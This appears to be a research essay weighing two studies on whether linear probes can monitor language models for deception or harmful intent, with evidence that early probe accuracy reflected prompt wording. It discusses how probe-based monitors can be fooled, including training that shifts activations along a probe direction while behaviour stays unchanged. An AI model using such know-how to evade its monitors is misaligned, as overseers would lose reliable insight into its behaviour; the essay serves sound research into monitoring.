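Some researchers propose running probes on a deployed model to detect deception or harmful intent. Xun and Fadnavis et al. draw opposite conclusions about this proposal from fairly similar results. In Xun's study, probes worked from the first checkpoint while steering mostly failed. Xun infers that probes are good for monitoring a model but poor for controlling it, and writes that the data support monitoring "strongly and unconditionally". Fadnavis et al. argue that if a model doesn't use the probe's direction,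 its computation can go wrong while the probe's output still looks normal.

Xun's inference holds only if the probe detects the property itself rather than a cue in the prompt. An experiment on harmful requests shows how easily a probe can fail to do this. Maruyama and Pace followed OLMo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints. At each one, their probe was the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. They describe their work as exploratory, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, so it deserves less weight than the papers. But its main result is what one would expect from the other untrained networks.

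Close to initialisation, the probes already had an AUROC of about 0.9. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so their vocabulary alone could separate them. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. On outside datasets that paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure, the score was about 0.5 to 0.7 at initialisation, then rose fairly steadily with training. Each probe was a difference of averages, which is about as inflexible as a probe can be, so the early 0.9 came from the prompts' wording rather than the probes' flexibility.

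A monitor that had an AUROC of 0.9 for this reason would be no better at detection than a classifier that reads the prompt, though it might need less extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. It would also fail when someone rephrased a request. For Xun to be right, probes must beat a text classifier on new kinds of prompts, and they must detect what the monitor is meant to detect. Xun tested neither condition. The study has no step-0 or tokens-only baseline, and its probes predicted the answers to templated tasks, not deception or harmful intent.

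Fadnavis and colleagues also rely on two assumptions. The first is that the model doesn't use what the probe detects, which their ablations don't settle. The second is that a monitor has to read something the model uses, which is doubtful. A thermometer can help a doctor detect an infection even though its reading has no effect on the infection. In the date task, the word "March" determines both the probe's output and what the model calculates, so the two will normally agree whether or not the model uses the probe's direction.

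Their geometric evidence doesn't help much. All their probes, including one they call a deception monitor, were nearly perpendicular to the DAS subspace, but random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it. They also write that the model has "silently abandoned" the probe's direction, but nothing in their results shows that the model ever used that direction.

Probing a direction the model doesn't use becomes a problem when something breaks the link between the probe's output and the model's behaviour. Fadnavis and colleagues broke it by editing the activations directly, which shifted the date calculation while the probe's output stayed close to the correct date. A user who can only send prompts can't make that edit. A more realistic danger is that developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor. If the model doesn't use the probe's direction, training can change the activations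 along it with little or no loss of performance, and the behaviour may not change. If the model does use it, this training is more likely to change the behaviour too, although the model could still learn to produce the behaviour another way.

Whether the model uses the information a probe reads matters more for some monitors than for others. A probe can reliably detect that a user has asked for something harmful even if the model ignores that information, because the request is in the prompt. A monitor for deception, however, has to predict what the model will do. A high score on labelled prompts isn't enough for that, because the probe could fire when the computation that produces deception is absent, or fail to fire when it is present.

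An experiment could test both positions by first comparing the probe with a text classifier on unfamiliar prompts. Researchers would then fine-tune the model to behave differently on the same prompts and check whether the original probe's output changes too. If it doesn't, the probe is detecting something about the prompt and would miss the change in behaviour.
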